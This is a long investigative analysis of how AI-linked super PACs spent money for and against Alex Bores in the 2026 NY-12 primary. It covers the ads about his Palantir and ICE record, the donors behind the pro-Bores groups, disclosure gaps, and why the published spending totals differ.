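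This was a weak argument for turning Manhattan Democrats against Bores. Leading the Future was asking them to reject a candidate for regulating an industry that most of them wanted regulated, and its donors included one of Trump's biggest supporters. Bores welcomed the argument, telling Wired in November that he wanted to thank the group for its "partnership" in drawing attention to the issue.

### The ads about Palantir and ICE

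Six weeks later Think Big switched to attacking Bores over his former job at Palantir, which works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 23 January 2026 Think Big paid $326,002 for cable, digital and print ads. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis during the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Most of the Democrats running in NY-12, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

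The ad claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* describes an ad in which the narrator says, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

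#### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019. He joined as a data scientist and left as one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and that his projects were for other agencies, including the Department of Justice and the Department of Veterans Affairs. His campaign says he refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract.

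Bores says he left Palantir because the company would not limit what ICE could do with its software. "I quit when they made the decision to renew without putting in safeguards," he said in 2022. According to his spokesperson, he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), published in the same week as the ad, compared this account with the dates:

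- Palantir was already working with ICE when Bores joined in 2014.
- Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said that it worked only with the part of ICE that investigated crimes such as trafficking, and not with the part that carried out deportations.
- In 2017 the Intercept reported that the deportation arm was using Palantir's system too. People inside and outside the company called for it to drop the contract.
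- Bores left in March 2019, after arranging a job at a company that made anti-money-laundering software.
- ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he had gone.

The last date doesn't fit well with Bores's 2022 statement that he quit when Palantir decided to renew. His campaign says he expected the renewal and left before it happened. That is plausible, since people leading a company's government business would probably know about a coming renewal. But Bores stayed for about two years after the public criticism began, and he hasn't described objecting inside the company beyond conversations with colleagues.

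Think Big's ad claimed that Bores built and sold technology for ICE, but there is no public evidence that he did. Think Big could fairly have criticised him for staying so long at a company that was helping ICE, but the ad went much further. Its claim may be based on a 2018 patent, carrying his name, for a database system. His campaign says Palantir used the software to read bank loan records for the Justice Department and never for ICE.

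Five current and former Palantir employees interviewed for Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* also considered the ad campaign opportunistic. Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, and others said Palantir's approach to its ICE work had changed since he left.

#### The cease-and-desist letter

Over the weekend after Think Big bought the ad, Bores's campaign wrote to the television stations and sent the group a letter demanding that it stop making "false and defamatory statements". Stations have to run a candidate's own ads unedited, but they can refuse an outside group's ad and may be liable for airing one that is defamatory. The campaign complained that Think Big had placed the order too late on Friday for stations to remove the ad before Monday.

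A defamation lawsuit would have been difficult to win, because US law requires a political candidate to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The case would also almost certainly have lasted beyond the primary.

Vlasto, who represented Think Big, accused Bores of hypocrisy and said he should disclose everything about his work at Palantir, including his pay and whether ICE had used any of the products he worked on. The question about ICE undermined the ad, because Think Big had already told voters that Bores's technology powered the agency.

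#### A Palantir founder's money

The charge of hypocrisy also applied to the network, which attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir but took money from Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big.

FEC records support him on that point. They show that Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission, about 2% of that super PAC's receipts at the time, and nothing to Think Big. It would therefore be wrong to say that Lonsdale paid for the ads. But Vlasto helped run the whole network, and he was willing to accept Palantir money for one part of it while another part told Democrats that such money should disqualify a candidate.

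Bores also took money from people at Palantir. He said its employees gave him $15,200 on the first day of his campaign, slightly more than 1% of the $1.2 million he raised that day.

#### Bloomberg's report

On 13 February, Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) raised a different challenge to his account. It reported that Bores had faced a claim over sexual comments while at the company, and it found conflicting accounts of his departure. Bores disputed the report. The claim would not show that he invented his objections to ICE, since an employee can have more than one reason for leaving a job, and it has no bearing on whether he built anything for the agency. But it was damaging for a candidate who had made his resignation part of his case for office.

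By then Think Big had spent more than $1 million on ads against him. That total rose to $2.4 million by early May and eventually reached about $8 million.

### Why spend so much on one candidate?

Hunt told NOTUS that Leading the Future would support leaders who wanted "a clear, consistent national framework" for AI that would help the United States stay ahead of China. This stated policy goal would be enough to explain why the group opposed Bores, who had written the RAISE Act and was running for a safe seat.

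Bores and other critics think the network was mainly trying to scare other politicians. "They're targeting me to make an example of me," he said, as quoted in TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions to thwart this former tech exec's Congressional bid*. The American Prospect made the same argument.

Such a strategy would appeal to a donor because spending in one race can influence legislators elsewhere. A budget of $100 million divided equally among the 435 House seats is only about $230,000 each, which does little in a competitive race. But a state legislator in Ohio who is considering an AI safety bill and hopes to run for Congress might see an industry group spend millions against Bores and decide to work on housing instead. The group would then have stopped a bill in Ohio without spending any money there. If a hundred other legislators made the same decision, $10 million would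 be a bargain. Bores compared the spending to a venture capital investment, since the returns to the industry "could be trillions".

This theory would explain how the group announced its plans. To deter the legislator in Ohio, the group needs her to know who attacked Bores, how much they spent and why. A press statement in November, followed soon by a large dollar figure, was a good way to tell her. If the group had only wanted to beat Bores, it would have had less reason to reveal its plans seven months before the vote, when he still had time to raise money from people who disliked the group.

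The theory also explains how ads about immigration could serve a campaign about AI. The ads had to give Manhattan voters a reason to reject Bores, and ICE was a more persuasive one than the RAISE Act. Other politicians already knew why the group was attacking him, so the ads didn't have to mention it. Fairshake's attacks on Porter had also left out its reason for opposing her.

The network also did not target Lasher, although he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. This suggests that it cared about more than how NY-12's next representative would vote on AI safety.

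None of this is conclusive. Writing a law usually matters more than co-sponsoring one, and Bores had a technical background that very few members of Congress share. He argued that the industry feared him for that background because opponents couldn't dismiss him as ignorant of the technology. The network may have wanted to keep an unusually capable opponent out of Congress and also been glad to frighten others. Campaigns often use whatever attack works best, so the ICE ads are weak evidence of a larger plan.

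Around June 2026, after spending millions against Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, Leading the Future endorsed the law. Its support makes it hard to argue that the law made Bores unfit for Congress. Vlasto cited the endorsement in a CNBC interview to deny that the group opposed state laws.

The best defence of the group's position is that a donor could accept New York's amended law and still want to stop Bores's plan for stricter federal rules. By the time of the endorsement, Hochul had weakened the New York law by removing the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The federal plan, which Bores had published in February, went well beyond the amended law. It included independent safety tests for powerful models and a tax on large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend".

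Other donors can weaken a strategy of deterrence by promising to protect the people it threatens. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they could raise questions about AI without fearing "that the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep".

### The complaint about hidden payments

In its 5 May complaint, Campaign Legal Center accused the network's super PACs Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide which consultants and advertising firms they paid. The complaint does not allege that they hid their donors.

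By the end of April, Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million on the campaign against Bores and on other races. Almost 97% of that went to one firm, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. About 95% of American Mission's spending went to another, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both firms were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave the address of a mailbox service in Nevada. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network.

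According to Think Big's reports, Lantern provided polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaigns normally hire different specialists for these jobs. Campaign Legal Center thinks the two firms simply passed the money on to others, and its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* calls the alternative "inconceivable".

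If a super PAC names only a shell company in its reports, rivals and journalists can't see whether it shares a consultant with a candidate's campaign, which matters under the rules on coordination. The complaint contains no evidence that a consultant was shared in NY-12.

The law on this point is not entirely clear. A political committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern or Summit Ridge.

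It also cites later cases in which the FEC took action. In one, the Louisiana Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm because he didn't want the company's name in his reports. The company had links to David Duke, a white supremacist. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

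Those cases had evidence of who finally received the money, which this complaint lacks. Campaign Legal Center doesn't know who owns Lantern or whom it paid. It infers from the dates, addresses and lack of other clients that people in the network set up both firms, and it wants the FEC to investigate. The inference is reasonable, but the FEC has not always accepted this kind of argument. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee, partly because they thought the duty to name subcontractors applied only when the first firm merely passed the money on. Campaign Legal Center challenged the dismissal in court.

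The FEC keeps the response to a complaint confidential until it closes the case, so any legal defence from the two super PACs may not become public for a long time. In early December 2026 the agency still had too few commissioners to open an investigation. In May, when Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about another super PAC, NOTUS warned that a decision might take years.

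## The groups that spent money to elect Bores

Leading the Future's threat to spend $10 million against Bores prompted other wealthy donors to support him. According to Fortune, they spent about $19 million for him, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Nearly all of their money went through four super PACs. The largest, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was part of a network that Anthropic had publicly supported, and Bores's opponents concluded that he was Anthropic's candidate. FEC filings support part of that claim. They also show that most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came from donors the public can't identify.

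### Public First Action and Jobs and Democracy PAC

Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025 to campaign for AI regulation and counter Leading the Future. Their network is structured much like Leading the Future's. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. A third super PAC, Public First, works with both parties. Unlike the similarly named nonprofit, it must disclose its donors.

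The two networks disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. Public First Action wants states to remain free to regulate AI until then. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race in February 2026, spending $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson later said the group joined so that politicians who favour AI regulation would not have to face the technology industry alone.

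The group spent over two-thirds of its money in the last two weeks before the vote. A filing by Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) put its spending for Bores at $3.9 million as of 9 June, and the eventual total was more than $13 million.

Carson said he would have been content with either of the leading candidates. He called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Spending $13 million to choose between two acceptable candidates is odd unless the aim was to influence politicians elsewhere. If Leading the Future wanted to deter a legislator in Ohio, for example, from writing an AI safety law, Public First Action needed to show her that someone who had written one could still win election.

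### Anthropic's gift

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. It said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic said it hoped to advance transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

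The announcement described the nonprofit's work as educating the public and promoting safeguards. It didn't mention any limit on campaign spending, and most journalists assumed there was none. Bloomberg Government's story that day was headlined *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected this for two months. Anthropic disclosed the gift's terms only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April. A gift with that restriction should fall outside the ban, but outsiders have to take the company's word for the terms.

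The misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action. Transformer argued that the group looked like a match for Leading the Future because a fast-growing AI company appeared to back it. That gave other donors more reason to join in and politicians more reason to believe that somebody would defend them. Transformer also suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. It was not one in NY-12, where Jobs and Democracy PAC alone went on to outspend Think Big.

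On 21 July, four weeks after the primary, Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit another $20 million. This time it stated the restriction in the announcement, and more broadly than in April, saying that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election. It also argued that governments should be able to slow or block the release of AI models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act had contained a ban of that kind until Hochul removed it.

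### Who paid for Jobs and Democracy PAC

Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by 30 September 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC data. That total covers several races, but most of the PAC's spending supported Bores.

| Source of the money | Amount | What the public can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, the nonprofit | $15.4 million | The donors are anonymous, apart from Anthropic |
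| Public First, the super PAC | $4.05 million | FEC reports name the donors, most of whose money came from Anthropic employees |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic researcher | $100,000 | Employee's gift |
| Girish Sastry, self-employed | $75,000 | Individual's gift |
| Todor Markov, listed as a Meta employee | $50,000 | Employee's gift |
| Everything else | About $1.1 million | The tracker's list of top donors accounts for very little of this |

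Anthropic itself doesn't appear in the list. Transformer found only two corporate political gifts from the company, the two to Public First Action.

The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Six Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million of the money raised. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million on 4 May. Four members of its technical staff, including Leike, gave another $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's list of donations. Nearly all the rest came from a Google DeepMind employee, who gave $250,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

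Public First did not report these gifts until 15 July, three weeks after the primary. The June gifts came just after 3 June, the cut-off for the last donor reports due before the vote. A voter who looked up Jobs and Democracy PAC in June therefore could not have discovered that Anthropic's chief executive had helped to fund it. The timing doesn't show that the donors were trying to hide, because the final fortnight is also when a campaign most needs money.

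#### The anonymous three-quarters

The bigger gap in the record is the $15.4 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC received from the nonprofit, about 74% of everything it raised. Carson told Brown and colleagues that Public First Action had collected $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

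If those figures are right, other donors had given at least $60 million by the end of June, more than enough to cover what the nonprofit sent to its super PACs. The filings are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim that its money was not used in the election, but they can't confirm it, because the nonprofit reports its transfers without saying whose money it used.

*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published by Transformer in April, criticized Public First Action for hiding its donors even though its first policy priority is "Accountability and Transparency". Public First Action was then the only AI nonprofit sending money to super PACs, and it declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had openly given $500,000 to the network's super PACs, thought the arrangement seemed "pretty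 standard".

Hiding donors is standard, but Leading the Future was more open about who funded its super PACs. They raised their money directly from donors they had to name, so the public could see that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans paid for most of Think Big's activities. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, also hides its donors, but there is no sign that it funded the ads against Bores.

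### How a restricted gift can free other money

Carson's figures illustrate how Anthropic's gift could free other money for campaigns. Suppose Public First Action has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend as much as possible on elections without passing the usual ceiling of half its spending. It can put just under $15 million into campaigns and has to spend the rest on work such as lobbying and public education.

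Now Anthropic adds $20 million for education only. The total budget rises to $50 million, and the ceiling on campaign work rises to just under $25 million. The group can pay for all its campaign work with other donors' money and spend Anthropic's $20 million, plus the remaining $5 million, on education. It can therefore spend $10 million more on elections while keeping its promise to Anthropic.

Whether this happened depends on what Public First Action would have done without the gift, which nobody outside the group knows. It may never have planned to spend up to the limit. But it sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC alone by the end of September, and to keep political spending below half of its total, it would have had to spend at least as much on other things. Anthropic's first gift could have paid for all of that other spending. The nonprofit's tax return, which probably won't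 be public before 2027, should show how it divided its spending, though not who its other donors were.

Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Transformer described a Public First Action ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to phone him in support of AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, the IRS might not count it as political activity.

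The restriction still meant that Public First Action couldn't use Anthropic's money for ads telling Manhattan Democrats to vote for Bores, and had to find other donors for them. It's fair to say that Anthropic strengthened the organisation behind the ads, but there's no evidence that it paid for them.

### Dream NYC

The super PAC Dream NYC supported only Bores. It was already spending in February 2026, when City & State (2026) noted that the group had registered with an address in Washington, D.C.

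The group's first donor was Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, who gave $50,000. According to Transformer, the group had raised roughly $400,000 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Ziegler and $100,000 from Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street. Ziegler eventually gave a total of $790,000. Transformer at first called him the group's creator, then corrected the article to say that he was its first and initially its only donor.

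In a filing for a batch of mailers, Dream NYC (2026) reported that it had spent $1.67 million on the race by 10 June. Jorge Badillo signed that filing as well as Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings that month. Two super PACs are allowed to share a treasurer and plan their ads together if they stay independent of the candidate, so his signature shows only that the groups had some contact or hired the same professional.

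Transformer reported that a government accountability group saw ties between Dream NYC and the Bores campaign close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination. The FEC still lacked enough commissioners to determine whether any had occurred.

### You Can Push Back

You Can Push Back was the easiest of the four groups to trace because nearly all its money came from one man. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, launched the super PAC. You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that he had given $3,514,412 of its $3,515,912 in total receipts by the end of May. The other $1,500 came from a law firm that had covered a bill.

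The group reported $1.9 million in independent expenditures for Bores before May. It reported none in May, but paid consultants about $870,000 that month, including $350,000 for a field programme to contact voters in person. It eventually spent $3.3 million backing Bores, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Larsen said that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. But the threat came from Leading the Future. Although Brockman gave money to the group and Lehane was involved in it early on, no public evidence shows that OpenAI itself threatened a candidate.

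You Can Push Back may also have used questionable tactics. Politico New York found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, and evidence suggesting a link to the group, according to a Verge article republished by The Verge Today. The group declined to comment. The evidence is weaker than it is against Build American AI, which admitted that its vendor had run fake accounts, but voters had the same interest in knowing who was behind the posts.

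### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June, during early voting and five days before the primary. Shaunna Thomas, who also co-founded the women's rights group UltraViolet, set it up with Leah Hunt-Hendrix, another Democratic organiser. The American Prospect reported that its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, and current and former tech workers.

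The union-backed group spent $250,000 on two videos for Bores that focused on Leading the Future's spending. One warned that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were trying to buy the seat and asked viewers to "send them a message". Adam Green, a founding board member of the group's sister nonprofit, Guardrails Action, said the aim was to turn the industry's volume of advertising "from an asset to a liability". He compared this to the backlash against Elon Musk's spending on a Wisconsin court election.

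The group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But the super PAC had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, so the $5 million probably included pledges or money held by the nonprofit.

Green said Anthropic, an ally in the race, had more money but didn't have "clean hands", because an AI company can't easily warn voters about what AI companies might do to their jobs and children.

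### Gifts from employees of AI companies

AI workers also gave directly to the Bores campaign, within the individual limit of $3,500 per election. By 4 June, Transformer's tracker showed donations from employees of Anthropic ($186,000), Google ($73,800), OpenAI ($57,500), Microsoft ($23,000) and Meta ($16,250). Later filings raised the total from Anthropic employees to $263,000 across 80 gifts.

The OpenAI donors included Jason Wolfe, the researcher who had criticised Leading the Future. He and several colleagues each gave Bores the full $7,000 for the primary and general elections, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president had given $12.5 million to the network attacking Bores, more than 200 times the total that the company's employees had given to his campaign.

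The employee figures are approximate, because the FEC publishes whatever employer the campaign reports. For example, different filings list Todor Markov, a donor to Jobs and Democracy PAC, under OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Half of each $7,000 gift was for the general election, which Bores did not reach.

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argues that these gifts matter more than their size suggests. A campaign can spend direct contributions on staff, rallies or whatever message it thinks works best, while a super PAC has to guess what would help the campaign. The article attributes the scale of the giving partly to high salaries and partly to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they think their money will do the most good. Anthropic said its employees donate as private citizens.

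Still, $263,000 is about 2% of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores. The direct gifts helped his opponents more, as evidence that he depended on people outside the district. In February, City & State calculated that only 16% of donations to his campaign came from Manhattan. The campaign had just held a fundraiser in San Francisco. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, replied that, with $10 million against him, he was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it".

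### Was Bores Anthropic's candidate?

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" had set out to send Bores to Congress. Leading the Future called him the only candidate bought and paid for. Bores's rivals took up the argument, and Jack Schlossberg told him in a debate, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Schlossberg thought the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

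Bores rejected the comparison. "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another," he said in a statement to Brown and colleagues, pointing out that teachers and progressive activists also supported him. Carson made a similar point about his own network: "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out." He added that all of them had wealthy supporters.

#### What the filings show

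People with ties to Anthropic paid for a large part of the campaign for Bores. Its employees gave about $4 million to Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Dream NYC, and Larsen, an Anthropic investor, gave $3.5 million. Some of the employees' money may have gone to other races, but if all of it went to Bores, these donors supplied about 40% of the $19 million spent for him. Anthropic employees or investors could have given more through the nonprofit Public First Action without being named. Vlasto's phrase "its investors" was accurate for Larsen, as was "dark-money groups" for Public First Action.

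Other parts of the charge were exaggerated. Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic's "network of outside groups" had spent $21 million through "5 dark-money super PACs". Larsen's super PAC wasn't dark money, since its reports named him. Guardrails Alliance was funded by union and progressive donors, and a board member of its sister nonprofit had publicly criticised Anthropic. Citation Needed, which tracks both networks critically, also describes the Public First super PAC as funded chiefly by Anthropic, but the FEC records show gifts from Anthropic's employees.

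The order of events favours Bores. He introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, eight months before Carson and Stewart founded Public First Action. Leading the Future announced its campaign against him in November, three months before Anthropic made its gift and Jobs and Democracy PAC first spent money to support him. The New Republic quoted Leading the Future as saying that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, a claim that doesn't fit those dates.

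Bores was outspent in January, but not by the end of the race. A week before the vote, the groups supporting him had spent more than $10 million. In an essay for the Nation at that time, he wrote at length about the $10 million spent against him and said that "the only answer to organized money is organized people". He didn't mention the groups supporting him.

#### One standard for both companies

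Greg Brockman and Amodei both gave their own money to super PACs, so it would be inconsistent to treat one man's gift as tying a super PAC to his company and the other's as personal. The Brockmans gave $25 million, a third of what Leading the Future raised, while Amodei gave $1 million. Measured by executives' donations, OpenAI's connection is much larger.

The comparison reverses for company money. Anthropic openly gave $20 million to the nonprofit that leads one network before the primary. No public record shows a gift from OpenAI to the other network, though Leamer's text messages leave some doubt about Build American AI. But Leading the Future accepted $100,000 linked to Perplexity. Transformer describes Perplexity as a government contractor and says the money came through a technically separate entity, Perplex AI.

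#### The objection from the left

Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers in Democratic primaries, saw little reason to distinguish between the companies. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) compared all the AI super PACs to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, saying that they take vague names, spend heavily in safe Democratic seats and run ads that don't mention their real interest. Andrabi didn't discuss Bores, and his main example was a North Carolina primary in which Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million against a candidate who had Justice Democrats' support and wanted to ban new data centres.

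In March, before Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its gift, Andrabi called Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic's super PAC". The filings don't support calling it Anthropic's. But his larger objection was that very rich people in one industry were deciding which Democrats could afford to compete, and that voters often couldn't tell who those people were. That objection applies whether the money came from the company or its employees, and Carson more or less conceded it in his remark about wealthy supporters.

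Larsen and Carson would answer that otherwise Leading the Future would have spent its millions unopposed. That is a reasonable defence of entering the race, but it doesn't explain why Public First Action kept its donors anonymous, since it could have matched Think Big's ads without doing so.

Bores's policies are the best evidence that he wasn't simply serving Anthropic's interests. His federal plan included independent safety tests and a tax on large AI companies, which Anthropic would have had to pay. The company might still have gained if stricter rules had hurt its competitors more, as critics suspect. Anthropic denied any such motive, writing that good governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

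FEC reports can't establish motives. But voters could worry about the money without believing that Bores had made a deal with anyone. If he had won, he could have helped write AI laws governing a company where some of his most generous supporters worked.

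## How much was spent, and why the published totals differ

AI-linked groups spent between $27 million and $29 million on the NY-12 primary, about 70% of it to elect Bores. Published totals for the race range from $21 million to more than $40 million, mostly because journalists counted different groups. A smaller part of the difference comes from a disagreement over how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent.

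### Adding up the groups

The published totals rest mainly on super PACs' 24-hour and 48-hour reports, so they depend on when they were compiled. On 10 June, for example, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported another $458,000 for ads it had released the day before (FEC, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). A total compiled that morning would have left out this spending.

The published totals for spending against Bores agree closely. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page in its campaign finance tracker, put the sum at $8.16 million on 1 December 2026, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives $8.2 million.

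The two trackers give different totals for Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending in support of Bores. Citation Needed counts $13.2 million, while Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* counts $15.03 million. Both take their data from the FEC, so at least one has missed some spending or counted some twice. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker combines the quick reports with the fuller ones that committees file later. The later reports may have included spending that the quick ones missed. But the same purchase can also appear in both, and software that fails to match the two entries will count it twice.

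The lower figure may also be too high. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows Jobs and Democracy PAC repeatedly reporting the same amounts in mid-June: $294,142 for digital ads six times, $114,285 for digital ads five times, and three other amounts three times each. If every repeat were a duplicate, the PAC's total would fall by about $2.6 million, to $10.6 million. But the repeats may be separate purchases, since a buyer can split a large order into equal parts.

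The PAC's overall accounts provide a rough check. By the end of September it had spent $20.07 million in total. Its ads in other races cost about $3.5 million, which leaves at least $16.6 million for spending on Bores and overheads such as staff and polling. If it spent $15 million on Bores, its overheads were about $1.6 million. If it spent only $10.6 million, they were about $6 million, which is a lot for a group that exists to buy ads. The repeats are therefore probably not all duplicates, and the higher figure is slightly more likely. This isn't conclusive, because the PAC could have used some of the money in other ways, such as gifts to other committees.

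The smaller groups supporting Bores add about $5.4 million. You Can Push Back spent $3.3 million and Dream NYC about $1.8 million. Guardrails Alliance reported two purchases totaling $285,000, both marked as estimates.

| Group | Position on Bores | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $8.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $13.2 million | $15.0 million |
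| You Can Push Back | For | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| **All groups for Bores** | | **$18.6 million** | **$20.4 million** |
| **All AI-linked groups** | | **$26.8 million** | **$28.6 million** |

### What each published total counts

The smallest total, $21.3 million, comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the Intercept. It counts only spending by the two main networks, represented in this race by Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC.

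Leading the Future told The New Republic that pro-Bores groups alone had spent $21 million, which is more than either count in the table supports.

An NPR report on the race, carried by the radio station WYSU, gives two totals. The first is more than $23 million spent by groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which matches the combined spending of the two networks and Dream NYC, whose main donor worked at Anthropic. The second is more than $29 million spent by "AI and tech groups" for and against Bores, which is close to the higher count of $28.6 million. NPR updated the report several times, but a photo caption still gives a total of $15 million from before the vote.

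The $27 million total comes from a Fortune article, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). That total combines $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million spent against him, which agrees with the lower count. The article's opening attributes all of this spending to the two companies, although no public record shows either of them paying for an ad in the race. Some coverage used $26 million, probably because it counted the same groups slightly earlier or left out the smallest.

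The largest total covers all outside money, including groups with no interest in AI. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026), also in Fortune, reports that this total "topped $40 million" and links the figure to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), which doesn't contain it. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) lists two other large groups in the race. Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into Stand for New York, which supported Lasher, and Nuestro PAC had spent more than $3 million against Lasher by 19 June. Adding both to the AI-linked groups gives between $40 million and $42 million, consistent with the Fortune figure, assuming that Stand for New York spent all of Bloomberg's gift. Campbell and Wuthmann, using FEC records, had found more than $39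 million.

| Published total | Where it appeared | What it counts | Sum from the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two main networks, for and against Bores | $21.4 million |
| More than $23 million | WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | $23.2 million |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | All AI-linked groups | $26.8 million |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | "AI and tech groups" | $28.6 million, on the higher count |
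| More than $40 million | Gioino | All outside groups | $40 million to $42 million |

Nuestro PAC may belong with the AI-linked groups, though the evidence is weak. Counting it would raise the AI-linked total to about $30 million or more. Nuestro says it promotes Latino interests, but no leading candidate in NY-12 was Latino. One of its major donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State suggested that Nuestro's ads might therefore be part of the fight over AI. But any money from Schmidt's fund would have passed through two organisations, and nobody has shown that it paid for the ads or that he knew about them.

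### When Bores's supporters overtook his opponents

The table gives the running totals on each side. The figures marked "at least" leave out groups whose spending by that date is unclear.

| Date in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | At least $0.45 million | $1.1 million |
| March | At least $0.6 million | About $2.0 million |
| Early May | At least $2.5 million | $2.4 million |
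| 22 May | At least $4.6 million | $3.7 million |
| 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| 17 June | More than $10 million | $7.6 million |
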